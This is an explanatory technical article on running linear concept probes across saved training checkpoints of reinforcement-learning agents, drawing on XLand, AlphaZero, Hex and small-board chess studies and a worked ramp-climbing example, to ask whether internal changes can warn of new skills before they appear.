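# Probing training checkpoints for early warning of new capabilities in open-ended agent training

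## Open-ended training, checkpoints and concept probes

Open-ended training gives an artificial agent a changing series of tasks with no final one. Often a program generates the tasks and adjusts them to what the agent can already do. Agents trained this way sometimes pick up skills that their developers did not plan, and the developers may find out only when the agent uses one. Concept probes might reveal these skills sooner. A probe is a small statistical model that extracts one specified piece of information, such as whether a wall blocks the agent's path, from the numbers inside the agent's neural network. Developers routinely save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, so they can run the same probes on every copy and look for internal changes that precede a new skill. It is not yet known whether such changes come early and reliably enough to serve as a warning, and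 the direct evidence comes from a few game-playing agents.

### Reinforcement learning and XLand

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by acting. At each step it receives an observation and picks an action according to its policy, the rule (usually a neural network) that turns observations into actions. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to raise the expected sum of future rewards, which Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, write as

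$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where π is the policy, r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. Most of their paper concerns where the environments should come from. An agent learns nothing more from a fixed environment that it has mastered, and very little from one far beyond its abilities. They therefore argue for a search that keeps finding new tasks at the boundary of what the agent can do.

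DeepMind had already built a process of this kind. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D space where a program assembles each task from a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is a landscape of tiles at different heights, with ramps between levels and loose cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. The game gives each player a goal, written as a logical combination of simple relations, such as holding the purple sphere while near the yellow one, or seeing the opponent. A player earns one point for every step on which its goal is satisfied. An episode lasts 900 steps, about two minutes of simulated time. The agent receives a first-person image, a signal for whether it is holding something, and the text of its goal, but never its own score.

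Three nested processes keep changing the training tasks. The innermost process filters candidate tasks by running ten episodes of each with the agent and ten with a control policy that acts at random. It keeps a task only if the agent seldom scores highly but reliably beats the random policy, and the random policy does badly. With one set of example thresholds, a task is dropped if the agent earns more than 450 of the 900 points in any of its ten episodes. The second process adjusts these thresholds across a population of agents training in parallel. When one agent clearly outperforms another, the system replaces the weaker agent's parameters with the stronger one's and copies its filter settings with small mutations. In the third process, DeepMind trained five generations of such populations, with each new generation learning at first by imitating the best agent of the previous one. The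 reward also changed between generations. In the first two, the agent earned points for reaching a goal and then for undoing it.

When Stooke and colleagues removed the filter and left the rest of a later-generation setup unchanged, performance fell by about 65 per cent. With the filter in place, the training tasks drifted towards stronger opponents and more competitive games, although no one had set the system up to favour either.

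This design makes it harder to track how a network changes over time. An agent's parameters can jump in a single step when the system overwrites them with a rival's, and each generation begins with a new network. To trace one learner's history through saved checkpoints, a researcher therefore has to follow the line of descent.

### Progress without a final task

Plotting an average score, the usual way to follow training, works poorly in XLand because the best possible return on one task can be many times the best return on another. The average mostly reflects the tasks with high returns and hides complete failure on a small class of tasks. Stooke and colleagues instead divided the agent's result on each task by the best that any known mix of agents could achieve, sorted the results, and recorded the score at every percentile from 0 to 50. They counted one agent as better than another only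 if it did at least as well at all 51 points and strictly better at one or more, so two agents can easily be incomparable. The standard that guided training also changed over time, since each generation added its best agent to the pool used to set it.

Google DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) reports that each agent of the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, which covered about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. That agent scored at least one point on every test task that a human could solve. This result is nearly useless for learning which skills the agent has, so the researchers wrote 42 tasks by hand and watched how it behaved on them.

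In one task, a purple pyramid sat on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it. The training worlds always included a way up, so the agent could not have met this problem before. It circled the block and began throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one edge resting on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with a gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid. Stooke and colleagues leave open whether the agent was searching for a hidden ramp or just had a general habit of moving objects around when nothing else works. Google DeepMind describes behaviours that often look accidental but occur consistently. The same agent failed on tasks that needed several ramps, and when it had to build a ramp across a chasm, it fell in and did not get out.

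The agent had learned at least part of a skill that nobody had planned, and the developers saw it because someone had written a test for it. They also played 13 saved copies of the final-generation agent against each other and found that later copies were better at hide and seek, a game absent from training. These comparisons were all behavioural. The researchers examined the network's internals only in the finished agent.

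The leading agents of 2025 and 2026 have a different starting point. SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini model that plays commercial video games through keyboard and mouse (SIMA Team, 2025, *SIMA 2*). It learned mostly from recordings of human play, then from reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. Open-ended training follows, in which one Gemini model sets tasks in an unfamiliar game, another scores the attempts, and the agent trains on the results. Models can now generate the worlds too. Google DeepMind (2025) presented Genie 3, which generates explorable scenes, as a way to give agents an "unlimited curriculum" of environments. Scenes in its successor, Genie 4, stay consistent for up to two minutes, the length of an XLand episode. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, which reports this figure, calls it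 short for a long training run.

### The ramp example

The worked numbers come from an invented case, the ramp example. An agent practises in generated worlds that contain walls and movable ramps. At some point it may learn to push a ramp against a wall and climb over, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did, though no training task requires this. Training runs for ten days at 1 billion environment steps a day, or 10 billion steps in total. The developers save a copy of the network every 50 million steps (72 minutes), for a total of 200 copies. The network has 10 layers, and the monitoring team has picked 40 pieces of information to look for.

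The invented run is small compared with XLand training, in which an agent processed roughly 50,000 steps a second, or 4.3 billion a day. At that rate, 200 billion steps take about 46 days.

An *activation* is a number that one unit of the network computes while the network processes an input. When the agent faces a wall, each layer produces a list of perhaps a few hundred activations, and the list changes when the agent turns towards open ground. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the network's parameters saved at one point in training. Loading checkpoint 120 of the ramp run restores the agent as it was at step 6 billion, and the team can then put that agent in any world and record its activations.

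A *concept* is a function, specified in advance, that gives each input or situation a value or a class. "A movable ramp is touching the wall" is a concept: the simulator can settle it as true or false for every frame, whatever the agent does. A *linear probe* is a linear model trained to predict a concept from the activations. For a true-or-false concept it typically has the form

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

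where h is the list of activations at one layer, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The team fits w and b on labelled frames and leaves the agent's own network untouched. If the probe then predicts well on frames it was not fitted on, the concept is decodable from that layer at that checkpoint. If the ramp-touching probe does no better than guessing at checkpoint 20 and gets nine frames in ten right at checkpoint 90, something relevant in the network has probably changed.

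Stooke and colleagues did something close to this on their finished agent. They collected activations from 30,000 episodes, grouped similar patterns without using any labels, and checked whether a pattern's group predicted a property of the situation. They counted a property as present in the activations if the balanced accuracy was at least 0.8. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on cases where the property holds and on cases where it does not, so guessing gives 0.5. The agent's activations met this threshold for whether it was holding an object and for whether it was currently earning reward, which it has to work out from what it sees. The reward result is a little less surprising because training included an extra objective that taught the network to predict the relations relevant to its goal. Since they tested only the finished agent, their results don't show when these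 properties became decodable. Finding that out requires repeating the measurement across checkpoints, as researchers later did with the chess program AlphaZero.

The *event* is the first time behaviour meets a fixed criterion for having the skill. In the ramp example, it might be the first checkpoint at which the agent uses a ramp it has moved to get over the wall in at least 50 of 100 fixed test worlds. A single success would be a poor criterion because it could be luck, as the slab example in XLand suggests. *Lead time* is the training time from an alarm to the event, and it is negative if the alarm comes after the event. An alarm at step 6.0 billion and an event at step 6.3 billion give a lead time of 300 million steps, or a little over seven hours. A *false alarm* is an alarm for a skill that does not arrive. For example, the ramp-touching probe might jump and the team might halt the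 run to investigate, but by step 10 billion the agent has still never used a ramp to cross a wall.

### What has to hold for a warning

The claim under test is that probes on training checkpoints can flag a new skill before it appears in the agent's behaviour. Useful warning of any given skill requires that its components become decodable before the skill appears, that someone has a probe for them, and that there is enough time in between to act.

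A concept may become decodable too early to warn of a new skill. An agent that walks around needs some internal record of walls and ramps, so probes for those may work from the start of training and show no change while the skill forms. This could be a worse problem for an agent like SIMA 2, which starts from a model already trained on a large amount of text and visual data, though the SIMA Team did not test it. Probes can also succeed too late, because a network need not encode whether a ramp would reach the top of a wall until that information helps earn reward, which happens only once the agent is moving ramps. In XLand, Stooke and colleagues could decode the state of the relations that the agent was acting on, but when they included relations from goal options it might not be pursuing, the information was missing from every module they examined. This hints that a network may mainly represent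 what it is already using, in which case probes would give little warning of a new skill.

Reinforcement learning poses another difficulty because it strengthens actions that the agent has already tried, so some clumsy or accidental ramp-pushing has to happen before the skill can grow. A weak form of the behaviour may well appear before the probes detect the concept. The probes would then need to improve on a simple log of how often ramps end up next to walls.

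Having the right probe depends mostly on foresight. XLand's games draw on roughly 200 basic relations, such as near, on, holding and seeing, and a patient team could build a probe for each. But the slab trick depended on other facts, namely that a slab propped on a ledge works as a ramp and that freezing keeps it there. A team that knew that every training world had a way up would have had no obvious reason to probe for either. By probing for 40 concepts, the ramp team is betting that some of them will also be ingredients of a skill it has not imagined.

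One XLand result shows how short the gap could be. The finished agent never scored on a task that required it to lure another player onto a particular floor. DeepMind then trained it on only an easy version of that task for 100 million steps, about 30 minutes, and it scored consistently. Open-ended training spreads practice over many tasks, so a skill would presumably take longer to form there, but nobody has measured how much longer. In the ramp example, 100 million steps is two checkpoint intervals. An internal change that begins just after one checkpoint stays invisible until the next, 72 minutes later. The team then has to run the probes, check that the result isn't a fluke, and decide what to do while the agent keeps training.

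## Building a probe battery and running it across checkpoints

A probe battery is a set of probes, covering many concepts, that a team runs on every checkpoint it examines. To build one, the team writes each concept as a function and collects situations in which the function's value varies. It then records each checkpoint's activations in those situations and fits a small regression for every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint. The most complete example is *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), which follows a chess program through a million training steps.

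AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. During play, a tree search uses the network to look ahead, and training then pushes the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search ranked highest. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search.

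### Concepts and positions

One simple concept in the chess study is a function c(z₀) of the network input z₀ that equals 1 if the player to move still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many others come from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that scores a position by combining hand-written formulas for material (the total value of the pieces), mobility, threats and other features. The longer preprint of the study, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), lists 93 concepts from Stockfish. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, including whether a player can capture the opposing queen.

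They drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and computed every concept for every position. After removing duplicates, they sampled up to 100,000 positions to fit each probe, 30,000 to tune it and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Some of these concepts are rare, so the smallest balanced training set had 50,363 positions.

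### Fitting and scoring a probe

AlphaZero's network has 20 layers, and each produces 16,384 activations for a position, or 256 for each of the 64 squares. With so many activations and at most 100,000 examples, an ordinary regression could fit accidents of the sample. McGrath and colleagues therefore used sparse regression, which penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. For the activations z_d at layer d, the probe's weights are

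$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(g_w(z_d^{(i)}) - c(z_0^{(i)})\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

where N is the number of training positions, g_w is the probe's prediction and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers chose it by checking predictions on data that the probe had not been fitted on. For a yes-or-no concept, g_w has the same form as the ramp-touching probe. For a numerical concept, it is the same weighted sum without σ.

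They scored numerical concepts on the test positions with the coefficient of determination,

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - \hat{c}_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}$$

where ĉ_i is the probe's prediction for position i and c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always predicts the average scores 0. Suppose the ramp team probes for the distance between the agent and the nearest ramp. If the distances have a variance of 4 square metres and the probe's mean squared error is 1 square metre, r² is 0.75.

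The score has no lower limit, since a probe can do much worse than guessing the average on unfamiliar data. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) probes robot-control models for the positions of the robot's wrist and the object it is handling, and reports any score below −1 as −1. A monitor that averages scores over many concepts needs a similar rule, because one bad fit could otherwise dominate the average.

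For yes-or-no concepts, the chess score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing scores 0 and a probe with 90% accuracy scores 0.8.

### Baselines from the input, an untrained network and random labels

A high score may have little to do with what the network has learned. For instance, the difference in the number of pawns is a sum over the squares of the board, so a linear probe can compute it directly from the input. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same regression on the raw input and treated the result as layer zero. If a concept scores 0.9 at both layer zero and layer 10, the layers in between have added nothing that this method can detect.

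They also probed the network at training step 0, when its weights were still random. Random layers mix the inputs in many ways, and some mixtures may happen to track a concept. In *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) found an example in an agent that plays chess on a six-by-six board. Their probes could detect a material advantage and an available checkmate before the agent had trained at all. They attribute this to the network's size and its skip connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged.

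The remaining control replaces the true concept values with random ones. A probe that scores well on random targets must have memorised its training examples or benefited from a leak between the training and test sets. In the chess study, probes scored zero everywhere on this control. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of language models, reports 48.75 per cent accuracy on shuffled labels, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

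Once a concept clears these baselines, a rise in its r² means, fairly precisely, that more of the concept has become available in a form that a linear model can use. The network can only rearrange the information about a position that was already in its input. A higher r² does not show whether the network itself uses the concept in this form.

### When AlphaZero's concepts appeared

For many concepts, the scores stay low at every layer until around step 32,000, or 3.2 per cent of the way through training. In later checkpoints, they rise quickly across roughly the first ten layers and stay level through the rest.

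AlphaZero's play was changing over the same period. The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that AlphaZero learned piece values between steps 10,000 and 30,000, and that its opening play developed rapidly between steps 25,000 and 60,000. It also finds that human concepts start to account for the output of the value head, the part of the network that estimates the result, between steps 16,000 and 32,000. The Decoder's *AlphaZero learns human concepts* summarises the sequence as piece values first, then a burst of basic opening knowledge, then hundreds of thousands of steps of refinement.

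On these figures, the probe results rose at about the same time as play changed, with no visible lead. The general rise at 32,000 steps came inside the window for openings, shortly after its start, and just after the window for piece values. The comparison is loose because McGrath and colleagues were not looking for early warning, so they did not pair each concept with a skill that depends on it or set a criterion for when AlphaZero had acquired that skill. They also took moves directly from the network, without search. With search, AlphaZero may have played well sooner, which would make the probes look even later. AlphaZero put an updated network into its self-play games every 1,000 steps, so researchers with access to those networks could date both changes much more precisely.

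Checkpoint spacing would matter a lot. With 200 evenly spaced checkpoints, as in the ramp example, AlphaZero's training run would have had one every 5,000 steps. The opening window would run from checkpoint 5 to checkpoint 12, and the 188 after that would cover slower refinement.

Some probe scores fell later in training. Stockfish's score for threats became easier to predict from AlphaZero's activations and then harder again as the program grew stronger. After about 100,000 steps, the later layers also became less predictive of Stockfish's material score. AlphaZero had surely not forgotten what the pieces are worth, and the largest errors of a probe for Stockfish's total score suggest another explanation. In all 12 of these errors where the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. The network had apparently taken the coming capture into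 account, while Stockfish's formula had not. A monitor that treats every falling score as a lost skill would therefore raise false alarms when an agent's evaluations had become more accurate than the labels.

### Fixed situations or the agent's own play

McGrath and colleagues used the same archive of positions at every checkpoint, so any change in the score had to come from the network. The fixed set also saves computation, because the regression from raw input gives the same result every time and needs to run only once per concept. However, the positions come from human games, while the network learned only from its own games, which look nothing like human ones early in training.

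Situations from the agent's current play are more natural, but they change as the agent improves. *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports figures for this drift in nine Atari games. In *Seaquest*, 1.5 per cent of the states visited at the start of training carried a reward, compared with 7.5 per cent at the end. A probe that always predicted "no reward" would be 98.5 per cent accurate on the early data and 92.5 per cent on the late data, a drop caused only by the change in the data. Balancing the two classes removes this problem, though the rewarded states may still become easier or harder to recognise.

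When a concept concerns what the agent is about to do, the correct labels change with the agent, so new data must be collected at every checkpoint. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles.

No archive of games exists for the small boards Hammersborg and Strümke used, so they had all their saved agents play one another, with some randomness in the choice of moves, and sampled positions from the pooled games. This let them test every checkpoint on the same positions without any one checkpoint's style dominating. A team monitoring a live run could use only the agents saved so far, so its pool would contain no situations from an agent that has the new skill, which are the ones the team most needs.

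For the ramp run, a fixed set of scripted scenes would probably work better as the main test, with a smaller sample of the agent's recent play to check that the scenes have not become too artificial. If a score jumps on the agent's recent play but stays flat on the fixed scenes, the agent may only be spending more time near ramps.

### Refitting the probes and choosing layers

A network can change how it encodes information without losing it. Suppose that at checkpoint 90, unit 12 tracks whether a ramp is touching a wall, and at checkpoint 100, unit 40 does. A probe fitted at checkpoint 90 and then frozen will fail at checkpoint 100, even though the concept is just as decodable. McGrath and colleagues avoided this by fitting new weights for every concept, layer and checkpoint. *Beyond Fixed Directions* also fits separate probes when it compares a language model before and after reinforcement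 learning. Since the two sets share no parameters, any similarity between them must come from the models.

A more basic problem with using frozen probes for early warning is that fitting one requires a network in which the concept is already decodable, and there may be no such network before a new skill forms. An earlier run with the same concepts might supply one, but there is no reason to expect two networks that start from different random weights to use the same units for the same function.

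Frozen probes are more useful for concepts that the agent has already learned, where a sudden failure shows that the encoding has changed. It is less clear how much change they tolerate. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a preliminary test on language models before and after reinforcement learning. The frozen probes worked almost perfectly, but the models' activations had barely moved, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 between the two versions (1 means that the activations point in the same direction). The paper rightly discards the result, since models this similar can't show whether a probe survives change. An agent trained from random weights will change far more.

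It is hard to predict which layer will matter. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) probed an AlphaZero-style agent for nine patterns that human players learn in Hex, a board game in which players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. Probes scored best in the last layers when a pattern could win the game at once, and in the middle layers when the same pattern was useful only in the longer term. In six-by-six chess, Hammersborg and Strümke found that a threat to the queen showed up mainly in the first layers and being in check mainly in the last. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that in a six-layer model of movement through a grid, the accuracy of probes for the current subgoal jumps from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent around the middle layers.

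It is safest to probe every layer, at least until the team knows where a concept tends to appear. Reporting only the best layer's score at each checkpoint usually overstates how well the probe works, because the highest of several noisy scores is often high partly by chance. The team can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of situations and measuring its score on another.

### Why open-ended worlds are harder

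Chess programmers spent decades turning expert judgement into formulas, and McGrath and colleagues could reuse 93 of them. No comparable formulas exist for procedurally generated worlds of walls and ramps. The simulator does track every object's position, which is enough to label simple concepts. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* takes its labels from a simulator this way.

Other labels can come from the recording of an episode. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), another study of robot-control models, labels each moment t of an episode of length T with the fraction of time remaining, 1 − t/T. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (2025) trains a probe to predict how the state changes over the next K time steps, using the same kind of sparse regression as the chess study. These labels take almost no work to produce, but they depend on what the agent goes on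 to do. If an agent learns a shortcut and finishes in half the time, the fraction remaining at a given moment changes even if the agent sees an identical scene.

Concepts about possibilities take more work to label. The ramp team has to write a geometric test for "this ramp would reach the top of that wall", and it may need a route-planning program for "the agent could get over this wall somehow". If the planner misses a trick, such as propping a slab against a ledge, the labels will be wrong in just the cases where the agent has discovered something new.

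Positive examples are also hard to find. An agent that has not learned to use ramps will seldom place one squarely against a wall. If this happens in one frame out of 10,000, collecting 5,000 positive examples takes 50 million frames, which is as much experience as the agent gets between two checkpoints. The team therefore has to script the scenes. Lovering and colleagues did this for Hex, generating 2,500 boards for each pattern, with the pattern in different positions and random enemy pieces added. Boards without the pattern had the same pieces, but the ones that had formed the pattern were scattered at random, so a probe could not succeed by counting pieces. In the ramp world, the matching negative would show the same ramp near the same wall, with a gap too wide to cross.

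Scripted scenes can be unrepresentative without anyone noticing. Hammersborg and Strümke warn that subtle features of synthetic data may interfere with detection, particularly when a simulation stands in for the real world. For example, if the ramp team's script always placed the ramp at a right angle to the wall, a probe could learn to detect the angle.

Frames from the same episode also resemble one another much more than deduplicated chess positions do. A probe trained on one frame and tested on the next can score well by recognising the scene. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* therefore puts all frames from an episode in the same split. The resemblance also makes a test set less informative than the same number of independent frames would be. With 3,000 independent frames and an accuracy of 75 per cent, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points. If the frames come from 30 episodes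 of 100 nearly identical frames each, it is closer to 8 points, and a rise from 70 to 78 per cent could easily be chance.

Memory adds a problem that the chess study never faced. AlphaZero's input includes the recent history of the game, so a given input always produces the same activations. An agent in a 3D world usually has a recurrent network, whose activations depend on the current observation x_t and on what the network carries over from the previous step:

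$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

If the ramp team drops the agent into a scripted scene with an empty memory, h_{t−1} has a value it normally takes only at the start of an episode. The agent has no record of how the ramp moved or what lies behind it. A probe may miss a concept that the network encodes in ordinary play.

The team could let the agent explore normally and then move a ramp while the agent is looking away, but its memory would then contradict what it sees next. Feeding every checkpoint the same recorded sequence of observations keeps the history consistent and identical across checkpoints. But the recording shows the results of actions the checkpoint didn't take, and a later agent would have walked somewhere different. A simpler option is to build the scripted scene at the start of an episode and record activations only after the agent has moved around in it for 100 steps or so, though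 by then it may have wandered off or knocked the ramp away. Using two of these methods would at least show whether the timing of a rise depends on how the team created the memory.

### The cost of the ramp battery

With 40 concepts, 10 layers and 200 checkpoints, the full battery needs

$$40 \times 10 \times 200 = 80{,}000$$

fits, or 400 for each checkpoint. The untrained-network baseline is already among them if the team saves a copy at step 0, and the regression from raw input adds only 40 on a fixed set of scenes. Random targets double the total if the team runs them everywhere. Trying five values of λ for every probe would multiply it by five.

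Lovering and colleagues took 146 minutes on a desktop graphics card to probe nine concepts, with three random seeds, across 20 checkpoints of their main agent, which has eight layers of 512 units. That is one or two seconds per fit, depending on whether the 146 minutes includes the fits on their scrambled control boards. At the same speed, the ramp team would need about 20 to 40 hours for all 80,000 fits. The 400 fits for one checkpoint would take 6 to 12 minutes, well within the 72 minutes before the next checkpoint arrives. The Hex probes used only about 2,000 boards each, so larger training sets would take longer.

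A different penalty could make the fitting much cheaper. If the team penalises the squares of the weights instead of their absolute values, the best weights for a numerical concept have an exact formula:

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top c$$

Here X is the table of activations, with one row for each frame, c is the list of concept values and I is the identity matrix. The slow step is computing the inverse, which does not involve c. If all 40 concepts use the same frames, the team can compute the inverse once for each layer and checkpoint, or 2,000 times instead of 80,000. The weights will no longer be sparse, and with shared frames the team cannot balance the set separately for each concept. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) uses a single exact solution of this general kind to fit a new probe after every pass through the training data.

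Running the agent can take longer than fitting the probes. In the Hex study, generating the boards and recording the activations took 216 minutes out of about eight hours, more than any other part of the work. If the ramp team uses 3,000 scenes for each of its 40 concepts and gives the agent 100 steps in each scene to build up a memory, every checkpoint has to process 12 million steps. That is nearly a quarter of the 50 million steps that the agent trains on between checkpoints. A probing step takes less compute than a training step because it does not update the network, but the team would still want to share scenes between concepts. The time people need to write and check the 40 labelling functions and their scenes is harder to estimate.

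Hammersborg and Strümke's small-board study is an example of probing with modest resources. They trained one agent on a four-by-five board for 25,000 games and another on a six-by-six board for 200,000, whereas by their account AlphaZero needed about 44 million games to reach its peak. They probed for only four concepts but could generate as many positions as they liked, and they used 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples for each concept. The chess environment and probing code are public.

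On the smaller board, a representation of material advantage formed first. A threat to the opposing queen became decodable after about 30 rounds of training and an available checkmate after about 50, and all the scores levelled off by round 100. The researchers suggest that concepts tied to accidental early wins appear first, since a player who moves almost at random still benefits from having more pieces. They don't report when the agent's play reached comparable milestones, so we can't tell whether any concept came before the skill that uses it. The fourth concept, being in check, stayed only weakly decodable throughout, even though this agent learned to draw almost every game, the best possible result on that board, so a team waiting for that probe's score to rise would have missed the agent's mastery of the game.

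## Checking that a probe reads something the agent has learned and uses

If a probe for "a movable ramp is touching the wall" gets nine frames in ten right, there are three possible explanations. The agent's network may represent the concept and use it to choose actions. It may represent the concept without using it. Or it may represent only the positions of the ramp and the wall, and the probe itself learned to combine them.

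If the probe itself combines the two positions, it will work as soon as the network represents them, perhaps from the first checkpoint. A monitor that raises an alarm at a fixed score would then go off at the start of training, and the score would have little room to rise when the agent began to learn the skill. Hammersborg and Strümke's six-by-six chess agent would have set off two such alarms, because their probes detected two of the four concepts before any training. If the network represents the concept without using it, the score may rise partway through training, as the team hopes, but the agent may still never learn the skill.

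### Untrained networks and raw input

The easiest tests to run are the two baselines already in the battery, a probe of an untrained copy of the network and a probe of the raw input. A team needs both because an untrained network spreads the input over many more numbers, which can be enough for its probe to outperform the probe of the raw input.

The result on raw input depends on how the team fits the probe. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probes could predict each player's piece count from the input, but the difference between the two counts became predictable only after training. The penalty on large weights apparently stopped the probe from using enough squares to calculate the difference. So if the ramp team changes the penalty, it has to rerun the raw-input baseline.

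A probe can also score about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one for misleading reasons. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun and adjective. A linear probe was 96.6 per cent accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent accurate on a version in which the layers that process context had random weights, so training seemed to have added almost nothing. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the probe on the untrained version was mostly identifying individual words and assigning each its usual tag.

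### Control tasks and selectivity

They tested this with a control task. Each distinct word received one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help to predict these tags, so a probe can do well only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The selectivity of a probe is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

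On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, for a selectivity of 4.5. This larger probe was barely more accurate on the real task, but it could memorise nearly all of the control task. Selectivity also separated the trained second layer (31.4) from the untrained version (20.6), which accuracy had not done.

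Shrinking a flexible probe can make it more selective. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout (switching off random units while fitting), the most popular method, did not reliably improve selectivity.

This control differs from the random targets in the AlphaZero study, which gave each position its own random value and tested the probe only on new positions. Memorised values could not help there, so even a very flexible probe would score about zero. Such targets are therefore a poor measure of how much a probe can memorise. A control task needs to assign its random values to items that appear in both the training and test sets, as words do.

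In the ramp world, the recurring item could be the layout. Suppose the team randomly labels each of 200 layouts "true" or "false", and uses different episodes of every layout for fitting and testing. A linear probe gets 90 per cent on the ramp-touching concept and 58 per cent on the control, a selectivity of 32 points. A neural probe gets 93 and 85 per cent, a selectivity of 8 points. The neural probe is more accurate on the concept, but it can recognise most layouts. If ramps touch walls more often in some layouts than in others, it could score well without any information about contact, so the linear probe is the better choice for an alarm here.

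High selectivity is somewhat weaker evidence that a network encodes a property than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests, because control tasks measure memorising, and a probe can also combine facts that the network encodes separately. Hewitt and Liang's neural probe often labelled the last word of names like "Environmental Systems" as a plural proper noun. They suspect that it picked up the plural ending and the proper noun separately and combined them itself. A ramp probe could combine two positions in the same way.

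*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random tag creates a relatively trivial task, unlike natural language. A bigger problem for monitoring is that control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers switched to a random model. In Hewitt and Liang's data, it was instead higher on the untrained version (75.7 per cent) than on the trained second layer (65.2 per cent). This difference explains almost all of the trained layer's higher selectivity, since its accuracy on the real task was only 0.3 points higher. The ramp team should therefore plot both accuracies at every checkpoint, since selectivity could jump just because layouts have become harder to recognise.

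*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes an alternative to tuning the probe for selectivity. It scores a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, so the probe's complexity counts against it.

### Unfamiliar situations

A probe may also have learned a quirk of the scripted scenes, such as a fixed angle between the ramp and the wall. Ordinary test scenes won't reveal this, because the same script produced them. The team needs to test the probe, without retraining it, on scenes built another way.

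Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, ran this kind of test on a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search. They fitted probes for six strategic concepts, including knight outposts and control of the centre, on positions from a standard 1,500-position test suite. They then tested the probes on 240 positions, 40 for each concept, from Chess960, a variant in which the back-row pieces start in a random arrangement. The strategic concepts still apply in Chess960, but memorised openings are useless.

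Every probe did worse on Chess960. With a sparse linear method, accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent for knight outposts and from 77.2 to 72.9 per cent for control of the centre. The paper describes the overall drop as 10 to 20 per cent, but its results show drops of 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points across three probing methods and six concepts. With 40 positions for each concept, the smallest of these drops could be due to chance.

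Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns rather than an abstract understanding of the concepts. They may be right, since the model's play also falls closer to amateur level in Chess960. If so, the lower probe scores partly reflect the network's weakness in these positions. A monitoring team that sees such a drop should check how the agent behaves in the new scenes before concluding that the probe is at fault.

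Probe scores were highest in layers 2 to 5 and fell to 50–65 per cent by layer 15. The researchers interpret this as human concepts giving way to alien ones deeper in the network. But scores would also fall this way if the early probes were mostly reading the board, which is easiest to recover near the input. The researchers report no baseline from the raw input or an untrained network, so we can't tell whether the early probes were doing this.

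### Editing the activations

None of these tests can show whether the agent uses a concept. For that, the team has to change the activations and see whether behaviour changes. The simplest edit pushes them along the probe's own weights:

$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

where α sets the size of the push. The team could make the ramp-touching probe output "true" in a scene where the ramp stands two metres from the wall, and see whether the agent tries to climb. It should also try random directions with the same α, because a large enough push in any direction can disrupt an agent. Edits of this kind have changed the behaviour of an agent that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle.

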